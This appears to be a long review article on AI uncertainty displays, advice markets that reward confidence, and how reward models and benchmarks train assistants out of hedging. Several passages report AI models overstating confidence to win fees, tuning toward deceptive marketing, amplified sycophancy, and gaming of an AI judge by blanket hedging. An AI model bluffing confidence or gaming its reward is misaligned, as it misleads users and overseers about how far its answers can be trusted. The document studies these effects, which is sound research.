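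Marks on reasoning steps left agreement unchanged, but people checked outside sources less. Link clicks per question fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and web searches per question fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated studying the diagram as checking. That would be a problem, because the percentages in the diagram came from the same model as the answer.

The drop in web searches is less worrying, because people who saw the diagram mostly skipped searches when the AI was right. They made 0.34 searches per question when it was wrong and 0.16 when it was right, while people who saw no marks searched about equally often in both cases. Both groups did about equally well on the questions, so the marks may have saved effort without doing harm. The marks also made people less sure of their own answers, which is reasonable when about a third of those answers are wrong.

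### Colours that show which claims are supported

A colour scale can instead show how well each part of an answer matches a trusted document. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 208 IBM employees in total. In the first, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong, next to a source text they could assume was right. They rated the plain answer, then six marked versions. Some versions coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added numbers. The marks applied to either whole phrases or single terms.

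Colouring every phrase raised trust in the AI system from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second, which used medical and workplace questions. People in the second experiment also preferred the coloured version to all the others. People rated it easier to check than the plain answer in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second. Adding more detail by putting a number on every term lowered the rating for ease of checking from 4.81 to 3.57 in the second experiment.

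People trusted an AI more after seeing its errors marked in red. Most had already noticed that the answer was poor, and a system that correctly marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. The few who had thought the unmarked answer was accurate trusted the AI less once they saw the marks. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that the colours moved trust towards the right level. Part of the change may have happened even without the colours, since people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more average one the next time.

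These experiments measured opinions rather than decisions, and their colours were more reliable than a product's would be. The researchers chose the scores by hand in the first experiment and computed them in the second by comparing the flawed answer with a correct version. *HoT* (2025) tested marks that were generated automatically. It presents a method that highlights the facts a model uses in its reasoning, but warns that the highlights might make users accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, a second model rated each highlight so that an interface could make the less certain ones paler. It gave its top rating to 79% of the highlights in right answers and 73% of those in wrong ones, so most highlights in a wrong answer would still look fully reliable. The second model was judging whether the highlights were relevant and matched the question, not whether the answer was true.

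### Source labels

Links to sources have an advantage over confidence scores because users can inspect them without taking the AI's word. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, reading the AI's sources was one of the most common ways to check an answer, and asking the AI about its confidence was one of the least common. The interviewees wanted the interface to show the exact passage that supported each claim.

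A link to a source can reassure people who never open it. One interviewee said that a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research", though the same person had come across links to websites that didn't exist. Another said they skipped the sources when in a rush. Earlier research summarized by Sohn and colleagues found that displaying a citation can raise trust even when the source is irrelevant, and that trust drops sharply among people who open such a source. In the large experiment by Warren and colleagues, source labels at first earned slightly more trust than percentages.

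Opening a source helps only if the source bears on whether the answer is true. In a six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues, people who opened a source accepted the answer 58% of the time when the source supported it and 16% of the time when the source was about something else. The researchers had made half of the answers correct for each kind of source, so some of the answers people rejected because of an irrelevant source were probably correct.

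### Removing doubtful claims

A company could avoid showing doubt by leaving out whatever its system flags as wrong. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared this with highlighting. They gave 148 colleagues at their company short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. For the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", some participants saw the doubtful part highlighted in orange, and others saw the reliable part highlighted in blue. Others saw "[..]" in place of the doubtful part, or a vaguer version in which he moved "to another country in the 1950s".

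After each of four biographies, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the plain version:

| Version | Trust belief (1–5) | Trust intention (1–5) | Right judgments | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 2.26 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.46 | 66% | 37% |
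| Reliable claims highlighted | 3.31 | 2.48 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful claims removed | 3.87* | 2.83 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful claims made vague | 3.87* | 2.90 | 90% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the doubtful claims raised trust belief by 0.65 points. Trust intention was also higher, but not significantly, and people were slightly unwilling to use the system even with the best version. People were better at judging statements with these versions than when the doubtful claims were highlighted, but the improvement over the plain version could be due to chance. They didn't find the shortened biographies significantly less complete.

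In Do and Geyer's experiment, highlighting the doubtful claims did not measurably change trust, although it had raised trust in the experiments by Do and colleagues. This may be because everyone in the earlier experiments saw the plain answer first and then the marked ones, so the marks looked like an improvement. Do and Geyer's participants saw only one version, as real users of a single assistant do, so their result is probably the better guide to what those users would think. However, the groups had only about 30 people each, too few to detect a rise or fall in trust of up to half a point.

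Hiding false facts depends on identifying them correctly. Do and Geyer used human judgments of every fact and corrected the vague sentences by hand, so nothing false remained. An automatic detector would do worse. Suppose a biography has 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, and the detector flags 12 of the wrong ones and two of the right ones. Deleting the flagged facts leaves 20, three of them wrong. The text is much more accurate, but readers lose two true facts and have no hint that errors remain. Highlighting the same 14 facts would let readers recover the two true ones, but they would also have to read the 12 false ones.

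Many users might still prefer the shorter text. Do and Geyer describe an earlier study of AI-written code in which some people were puzzled that the AI highlighted its own mistakes and thought it shouldn't show the mistakes at all.

### Helping users decide what to check

Uncertainty marks show users where an answer might be wrong, but not which doubts matter or how to settle them. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI answers and highlight whatever seemed doubtful. The readers usually planned to search the web for names and dates, and to ask the AI about vague or unfamiliar terms. They were happy to ignore doubts that didn't affect their understanding. They wanted to see the most doubtful points first, with details only when they asked.

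The U-Lens system highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as places where two statements seem to conflict, and ranks them in a panel. Clicking on one opens a card that explains the problem and suggests what to do, such as searching the web, asking a follow-up question or leaving the point open. Readers can specify how much they know about the subject and how much detail they want.

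Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people, aged 18 to 26, who had to prepare an AI answer for a teammate and could check only a few statements. The comparison version estimated support in the same way but simply labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. With U-Lens, people checked more efficiently, made better choices about what to check and found the work less demanding. This suggests that organizing doubts can be more useful than just displaying them. But the study can't show whether ordinary users would open the panel, because participants were told to check, unlike someone who asks a quick question on a phone. It also didn't include a version without any marks.

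### Asking a question before answering

When an assistant is unsure what the user wants, it can ask instead of hedging. Asking would suit the model in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, which became much less certain when instructions were vague. It wouldn't help when the assistant is unsure what is true, as with a question like the one about Benadryl, because the user doesn't know the answer either.

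Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the effect on 180 people who made everyday choices with an AI, such as picking an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was visible on the screen. For example, the lock had to be working within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, then recommend a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. All the differences in the table are statistically significant:

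| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that it understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading each answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted right answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted answers with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra approval was deserved. People who had answered questions got recommendations that fitted their tastes, while the others got options picked at random and so asked for more changes to suit their tastes. But a better fit doesn't justify overlooking a missed deadline. People were also more likely to accept a faulty answer when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes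 people feel the matter is settled, or that seeing their own preference in the answer makes it look carefully considered.

Trust ratings didn't change significantly. A company that tracked trust and satisfaction would therefore see only favorable results, even though its users were accepting more errors.

### Why a display can please users and leave them worse informed

Of these designs, only hiding false claims clearly raised trust over a plain answer by improving the answer itself, and it relied on human fact-checkers. Whole-answer scores and marks on reasoning steps probably leave trust about the same, although they may lower it slightly. Shaded words, unopened links and clarifying questions can make users more accepting of an answer whether or not it is right. Colour highlights raised trust only among people who had also seen the plain version.

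People's reactions are an unreliable way to choose between these designs. *Trust Me on This* (2026) studied explanations attached to AI answers and found that people's trust didn't always match the quality of the answers. Some people ignored the explanations when they felt sure of their own knowledge. A display can also mislead people who use it sensibly, because it changes both where they check and how much they check.

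Suppose a long report contains 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. A careful reader checks 50 claims at random and finds ten errors. A display then flags 15 claims, eight of them wrong, and the reader checks only those. More than half of the checks now find an error, up from one in five, and the work takes less than a third of the time. The reader has good reason to like the display, even though 12 errors now remain instead of ten. The display would leave this reader better informed only if it flagged more than half of the errors, the share the reader found without it. Even a poor display would help someone who never checked anything before.

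## How competition between advisers rewards certainty

Users who dislike an assistant's hedges can switch to a rival that gives the same answer without them. Psychologists have set up small markets for advice to test whether such competition makes human advisers exaggerate their confidence.

### Selling advice on confidence alone

Don Moore, a co-author of the experiment in which free feedback hurt confident advisers who were wrong, also created a market for advice, which Ariely (2009) describes in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*. Volunteers earned money for guessing the weights of people in photographs, and before each guess they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Each adviser spread 100 percentage points over ten-pound ranges. One might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on the range to either side, while another put all 100% on 170–179. Before choosing an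 adviser, buyers saw the percentages but not the ranges, so they could tell only how sure each adviser was.

The surer advisers found more buyers. Over the rounds, advisers made their advice more and more precise, but it didn't become more accurate.

Preferring an adviser who claims to be 100% sure makes sense if advisers are honest. But an adviser who was only 70% sure could also claim 100%, and buyers couldn't tell the difference until they saw some results.

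Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a reprint of a New Scientist report on the eight-round experiment, says that buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but that their preference for confidence more than outweighed this. Avoiding those advisers wouldn't have been enough to protect honest ones anyway, because an equally skilled adviser who exaggerates has about the same record and still sells more. The honest adviser gains only if buyers punish a confident error more than a hedged one.

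*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) presents the full research in three studies. In the first, advisers competed with other sellers. In the second, each adviser had a single customer, who could buy or not. Advisers were overconfident in both studies, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. According to the New Scientist report, precision did not rise from round to round when there was only one adviser. In the third study, competition still drove overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

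Confidence had more influence in this market than it has when people choose an AI assistant, because users normally pick an assistant before they know how sure it will sound, and then they see the whole answer. The closest equivalent is a user who asks two assistants the same question and keeps the answer they prefer, but that user can still compare the reasons.

### Advisers who are losing the client

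An adviser can also adjust confidence to how well they are doing against a rival. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, tested this with about 120 people, who each played an adviser against a computer rival. In each round, a simulated client looking for a coin in a black or a white urn first chose which adviser to follow. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares equaled the chance that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser gave advice on a ten-step scale from "certainly black" to "certainly white".

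On average, people gave more confident advice than the grid justified, perhaps partly because a grid is hard to judge in half a second. But they were more overconfident when the client had chosen the rival, and misjudging the grid can't easily explain that. They exaggerated most when their own recent advice had been better than the rival's but the client had ignored them. The same pattern appeared in 16 groups in which real people played all three roles.

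Being ignored by the client had a modest effect, just over a quarter of a standard deviation, and about a third of the participants became more cautious instead. If companies behave as most participants did, a market leader will find it easier than a challenger to let its assistant hedge.

*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes an AI adviser entered in a quiz contest in which human team captains decided whether to use an AI's suggestions. During development, the developers noticed that long explanations and hedged answers made people less willing to use the suggestions. They switched to short answers with a brief reason and a calibrated confidence score, which still showed captains how uncertain the system was. The system helped them reach the highest overall score in the contest. The observation about hedged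 answers was informal and doesn't separate the effect of hedging from that of length.

### Why a contest for first place rewards extreme forecasts

A prize for whoever turns out to have the best forecast can be enough to make advisers exaggerate, even if nobody likes confidence for its own sake.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by stating what they believe. A common one pays 1 − (*y* − *x*)², where *y* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance expects to earn 0.84 by stating 80%, and less by stating any other probability.

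In Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, this forecaster faces a rival who believes the chance is 90% and reports it. Only the better score wins a prize. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, the rival scores better whenever the event happens, so the honest forecaster wins only if it doesn't, which is 20% of the time. By reporting anything above 90%, the forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the forecaster's chances under a different rule, explained below:

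| Report | Average score | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning in a weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.840 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 0.818 | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 0.800 | 80% | 48.5% |

Exaggerating a forecast to 95% lowers the forecaster's average score by less than 3% but makes winning four times as likely. The rival can respond by reporting 96%, and the two can keep outbidding each other. If a coin toss settles ties, both end up reporting 100%, because each then wins half the time and would win at most 20% of the time by reporting a lower number. Their customer is then told twice that the event is certain, though neither forecaster believes it.

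Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed a milder contest, in which each forecaster cares about both their own score and beating the other. They showed that such forecasters should typically still push their probabilities towards zero or one, so well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident simply because they are competing. A customer who understands this can correct for the exaggeration as long as surer forecasters still report higher numbers, but not once everyone reports 100%.

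Some forecasters have openly followed this logic. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the forecast with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding the prize by lottery. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of winning. The higher scorer's chance rises by half the difference between their scores, and the other's falls by the same amount. Honesty is then the best strategy, as the last column shows, although the gain is small. However, luck plays a large part when there are few events. They also proved that no contest without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. A market may work more like the lottery if customers divide their business among advisers according to how well each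 has done, and more like the contest if they give it all to whoever seems best.

### Bluffing without a rival

Even a single adviser has an incentive to sound certain, and competition adds to it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides, task by task, whether to pay an AI to do the work or do it herself. The AI has information about whether it will probably succeed, and it reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever she hands over the task, even if it then fails. She doesn't know how honest or able the AI is, and she learns something from results only when she uses it.

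In the two-round version, honest reporting isn't stable. If the user believed that every confident report was honest, she would blame failures on bad luck, and the AI would lose nothing by bluffing. If she trusts the AI enough to forgive one failure, it does best by always bluffing on hard tasks. If one failure would lose her trust, how often it bluffs depends on how much it values the current fee compared with the next one. For example, an AI that fails at 85% of hard tasks will always bluff on them if the current fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next one, and will bluff sometimes if it is worth less.

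Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the AI's part and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a version with real maths questions, the model was overconfident by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 in it. The gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9 in the game, which made its confidence a poorer guide to which answers to check. The results show that the incentive can increase overconfidence, but not that it does so in commercial assistants now, because the model was playing a role with fees at stake and a formula stood in for the user.

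### Buyers who keep records

Reputation can keep advisers more honest than these models suggest. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports laboratory experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest showed little sign of giving self-serving advice when clients could choose them by reputation. Requiring disclosure made things worse, because advisers then gave biased advice that clients found hard to detect. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins had competing experts testify to jurors, and the experts told enough of the truth to improve the jurors' decisions. Penalties for lying, or a threat of verification, helped more. These experiments concern biased or false advice rather than overconfidence, but they suggest that competition does less harm when someone checks the advice.

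*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shopping market in which six online stores each propose a product to an AI agent, which ranks the proposals for a shopper. Two stores were candid about limitations, two were balanced, and two exaggerated by using confident, one-sided language without inventing facts. The two exaggerating stores won 73–78% of the top places. When the agent kept a record of whether each store's earlier claims had matched the shopper's experience, their share fell to 36–41%, close to the one-third of the stores they made up. With this record, shoppers also bought the product that best matched their known tastes about six percentage points more often.

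Language models played every role in this market, and the agent got a review after each purchase. Few people get feedback on an AI's answers that quickly, and even fewer record it. Without such feedback, sellers can profit by adapting to their customers in ways that mislead them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models tuned to win over simulated customers increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

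### A break-even condition for hedging

A company that hedges accepts a small, frequent loss to avoid a larger, rarer one. A simple condition illustrates this trade-off, though it is not an estimate for any real product.

Let *h* be the repeat use that a hedge loses, and *d* the extra repeat use lost when a user discovers an error that the assistant stated confidently instead of hedging. Let *e* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and *c* the share of errors that users discover. A hedged answer is then a discovered error with probability *c* × *e*, and in those cases the hedge saves *d*. In all other cases it costs *h*. Hedging pays if

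*c* × *e* × *d* > (1 − *c* × *e*) × *h*.

If 40% of hedged answers are wrong and users discover a quarter of errors, only one hedge in ten pays off, so *d* must be more than nine times *h*. If users discover 80% of errors, *d* need be only about 2.1 times *h*. Here is how the required ratio changes with the quality of the hedges:

| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Users discover 25% of errors | Users discover 80% of errors |
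|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 9 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.6 |

A company can therefore make hedging cheaper by hedging on the right answers or by making errors easier to find.

Sah and colleagues' ratings of human advisers give a very rough idea of the ratio of *d* to *h*. Once people knew the truth, confidence lowered a wrong adviser's ratings by a little under twice as much as it raised advisers' ratings when people got no feedback. If *d* and *h* had the same ratio and 40% of hedged answers were wrong, users would have to discover about 90% of the errors for hedging to be the better strategy. If 80% were wrong, discovering nearly half would be enough. But those ratings came after five errors in a row and may not predict whether users return.

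The condition also assumes that users discover errors equally often whether or not the assistant hedges. But people check confident advisers less, so they would miss some confidently stated errors, and the true threshold is probably higher.

Competitors affect both sides of the condition. If no rival hedges, a user who is tired of hedges can easily switch to a more confident assistant, so *h* is large. A user let down by a confident error can switch only to other assistants that make them too, so *d* is small. If most rivals hedge well, *h* is small and *d* is large. A company could therefore lose users if it starts hedging before its rivals do, or if it still doesn't hedge once they all do.

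### How AI assistants differ from advisers in a contest

Many people use more than one AI assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, and 82.4% of the 170 who gave complete answers used two or more. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps also commonly use several AI models at once. Someone with two assistants can ask the second when the first hedges, so the first may lose that question but keep the user. Users can also compare answers, which exposes more of the errors that assistants state confidently. But *Beyond Benchmarks* recruited mainly from technology forums and professional networks, so ordinary users probably have fewer assistants.

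Habit also weakens the pressure to sound certain. In the same survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. That may be habit, or people who switch may be harder to please. Habit makes users slower to leave over either a hedge or an error, so it may reduce how much the choice between hedging and sounding certain matters without changing which is better. Bundling has the same effect, because an employee whose assistant comes with the office software can't easily replace it with one that sounds surer.

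Price can move far more business than tone is likely to. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) discusses OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. In mid-2025, closed models, which users can't download and run themselves, handled about 80% of the text processed there, even though open ones were much cheaper and nearly as good. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23%. Switching is harder for people with a long chat history, which doesn't transfer easily between companies. Another analysis of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), concluded that many customers will pay more for a model that is better or that they trust more. Neither analysis measured hedging, but a company whose assistant is much cheaper or more capable than its rivals' can lose some approval and still compete.

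People also use assistants for many kinds of work, and hedging matters only in some of them. A person who uses one mainly to write emails or edit text may rarely see "I'm not sure". Others use it for tasks such as programming, where errors show up quickly, and may apply what they learn about its reliability to questions they can't check. In Awan and colleagues' survey, false answers were among users' most common frustrations on every platform.

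Business buyers differ most from the customers in Radzevick and Moore's market because they can test an assistant before paying for it. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a buyer who tests every AI and picks the best can do nearly as well as with one that fully shares the buyer's goals, even if none of them does. This requires some weighted mix of the AIs' goals to come close to the buyer's. For example, if each medical AI favours a different company's drugs, the biases cancel out. The biases that come from companies trying to win customers from each other might also cancel out, but a shared interest in having people rely on AI instead of checking elsewhere would not.

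Some large buyers explicitly ask for hedges. In December 2025 the White House budget director sent US federal agencies a memo on what to put in contracts for language models. The memo, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, includes the principle that models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This gives sellers a commercial reason to hedge, whether or not individual users like it. But agencies only have to request documentation and a way for users to report problems, and the memo includes no test of whether a model hedges on the answers it is likely to get wrong.

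## How raters and tests teach models not to hedge

A model can learn not to hedge even if nobody at the company developing it decides that hedging loses customers. Companies shape their assistants with human ratings, scores from other AI models and test results, and all three can favour an unhedged answer over one that expresses doubt.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. Training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. When the raters are people, developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

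Raters can introduce a bias against hedges because they often can't check the answers and may judge them by how confident they sound, as people do with human advisers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias in four datasets of raters' choices between texts. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so raters chose the hedged text about 47% of the time. Some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were worse answers, in which case the bias was even smaller. Raters didn't favour emphatic certainty either. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

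The reward model turns these choices into scores. In the usual method, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

where *d* is A's score minus B's. If raters prefer plain answers to hedged ones 53% of the time, the gap *d* is about 0.12.

A real reward model can have a much larger gap between plain and hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues used questions about capital cities to test an open reward model trained on the same four datasets. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with a phrase of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. By the formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means that raters would pick the plain answer more than 99% of the time, far more often than they actually did. The raters had mostly judged longer texts, in which a hedge is one detail among many. In an answer as short as "I think it's Nouakchott", the hedge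 is half the text, so the reward model may have extrapolated too far from a slight tendency in the raters' choices to a kind of answer that was rare in its training data.

The last step can enlarge even a small gap, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain. Training usually raises the assistant's scores while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

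old probability × *e*^(β*r*),

where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes for high scores. Suppose an assistant starts by hedging half of its answers, and a hedge lowers the score by 0.12 but changes nothing else:

| Training pressure (β) | Answers with a hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 40 | 1% |

At β = 1, the assistant hedges about as often as raters chose a hedged answer. With more optimization pressure, it hedges far less often than that, because the plain answer always gets the higher score, even though nearly half of the raters would have picked the hedged one.

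Developers can also have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With four answers in the same example, a hedged one is kept only if all four contain a hedge, which happens one time in 16. The size of the gap makes no difference here, but if the answers also vary in accuracy and detail, a small gap will determine the choice less often.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but their proof covers any trait measured on a bounded scale. Broadly, training makes a trait rarer if answers with it tend to score lower. Training would therefore teach useful hedging only if the reward model scored hedged answers higher where the assistant is likely to be wrong.

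Consistent with this account, Zhou and colleagues found that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 used more phrases of doubt than of certainty before preference training, and the reverse afterward. When the researchers gave nine models exam questions in 2023 without asking about confidence, only 5% of the answers contained any phrase of doubt or certainty.

The answers in those comparisons could have differed in many ways besides hedging. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a confidence number to otherwise identical answers. Reward models consistently scored the version with a number from 7 to 10 higher than the version with a number from 0 to 3, even for answers that raters had rejected. After preference training, the assistants mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale.

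However, one of the two models that Leng and colleagues trained, a version of Llama 3, had lower calibration error on most of the test sets after ordinary preference training. This is likely because its answers became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed high.

### Current reward models

Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues used and the current leader on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and other subjects. A good reward model should rank answers as OpenAI's Model Spec does, with a hedged right answer above any wrong one and a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one.

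The first column of figures shows how much less often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one once the right answer had a hedge. The second comes from one large set of exam questions:

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the right answer was hedged | Scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (tested by Zhou and colleagues) | 9 points | 38% |
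| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 23 points | 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23 points | 6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (RewardBench2 leader) | 27 points | 2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 31 points | 3% |

The oldest model lost the least accuracy, but only because it was already close to guessing. The top model's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46%, which is worse than chance at choosing between a hedged right answer and an unhedged wrong one.

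The leader also penalized hedges whether or not it could identify the right answer. On the exam questions, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify the right answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. An assistant trained on such scores would get almost no signal about when to hedge. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one dataset of factual questions, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 63% of the time.

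Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it before the model computed a score. Hedging a right answer then changed accuracy by less than four points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The leader now scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on questions it couldn't, which is much closer to what a developer would want. But the researchers didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores, and they tested only open reward models. The ones large companies use internally may behave differently.

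Correcting one bias can also create another. *One Bias After Another* reports that some newer reward models, trained not to favour long answers, now score a long right answer below a shorter wrong one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns more generally that fixing one bias can shift the pressure of training onto another. So a reward model that favoured hedges could produce an assistant that hedges everything.

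Some developers already guard against that outcome. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a way to train image-captioning models using an AI judge that checks the claims in each caption. A model could game this judge by hedging throughout, so the method counts words such as "possibly", "perhaps" and "seems", and allows more of them in longer captions. It multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one over the limit, so five extra hedges cut the reward by 39%. This discourages blanket hedging, but it doesn't distinguish justified doubt from unjustified doubt.

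### AI judges with the answer key

AI models increasingly do the rating, both in training and in comparisons between finished models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges. Each was given a question, the correct answer and another model's response, and had to mark the response right or wrong.

Some AI judges accepted fewer correct responses when hedges were added, even though they had been given the correct answer and should have been able to ignore the hedges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct responses written by GPT-4, but 73.7% of the same responses with hedges. For a small version of Llama 3, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while for GPT-4 Turbo it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Three people who judged 100 of the plain responses agreed with the official verdicts 87.3% of the time, and three others who judged the hedged versions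 agreed 87.0% of the time.

The human result is consistent with the bias in the preference datasets, because these people had an answer key and the earlier raters generally didn't. It suggests that human raters can ignore hedges when they know the correct answer. Some of the AI judges' strictness may be defensible. One of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but...", which a grader could reasonably treat as declining to answer.

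The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In a comparison judged by a larger Llama 3 model, GPT-4o beat the older GPT-3.5 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to only GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8%. This comparison had no answer key, and all the judges date from 2024 or earlier. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, so current ones may penalize them less.

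### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also use benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, to guide their work. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up facts.

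If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess can only help. The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to say so in the instructions. The test picks a confidence threshold *t*, gives one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and takes away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects to earn

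*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is more than zero if *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, an error costs three points. (The paper gives the cost as two, but its own formula gives three.)

Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting six right and 24 wrong:

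| Threshold | Cost of an error | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

Under ordinary scoring, the model that guesses scores six points higher. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version will therefore choose the one that guesses, and training that rewards only right answers also encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the thresholds built into the main benchmarks, because a separate test of made-up facts would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. Critics of penalizing guesses reply that an assistant that often declined to answer would lose its users.

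The argument applies more to declining to answer than to hedging. On a multiple-choice test, "probably B" earns the same point as "B". Hedges can lose points when an AI model grades the answers, as in four of the ten benchmarks. The argument is also about the best strategy for a test-taker, and it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from tests.

### Rewarding wording that fits the model's confidence

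Developers can also reward hedges directly when they are warranted. Leng and colleagues changed the training reward so that stating high confidence raised it when an answer scored above the recent average and lowered it when the answer scored below. On one set of common-sense questions, this cut the Llama 3 model's calibration error to 0.05, from 0.17 with ordinary training. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, but the model's stated confidence was still not much better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (discrimination stayed at 0.58).

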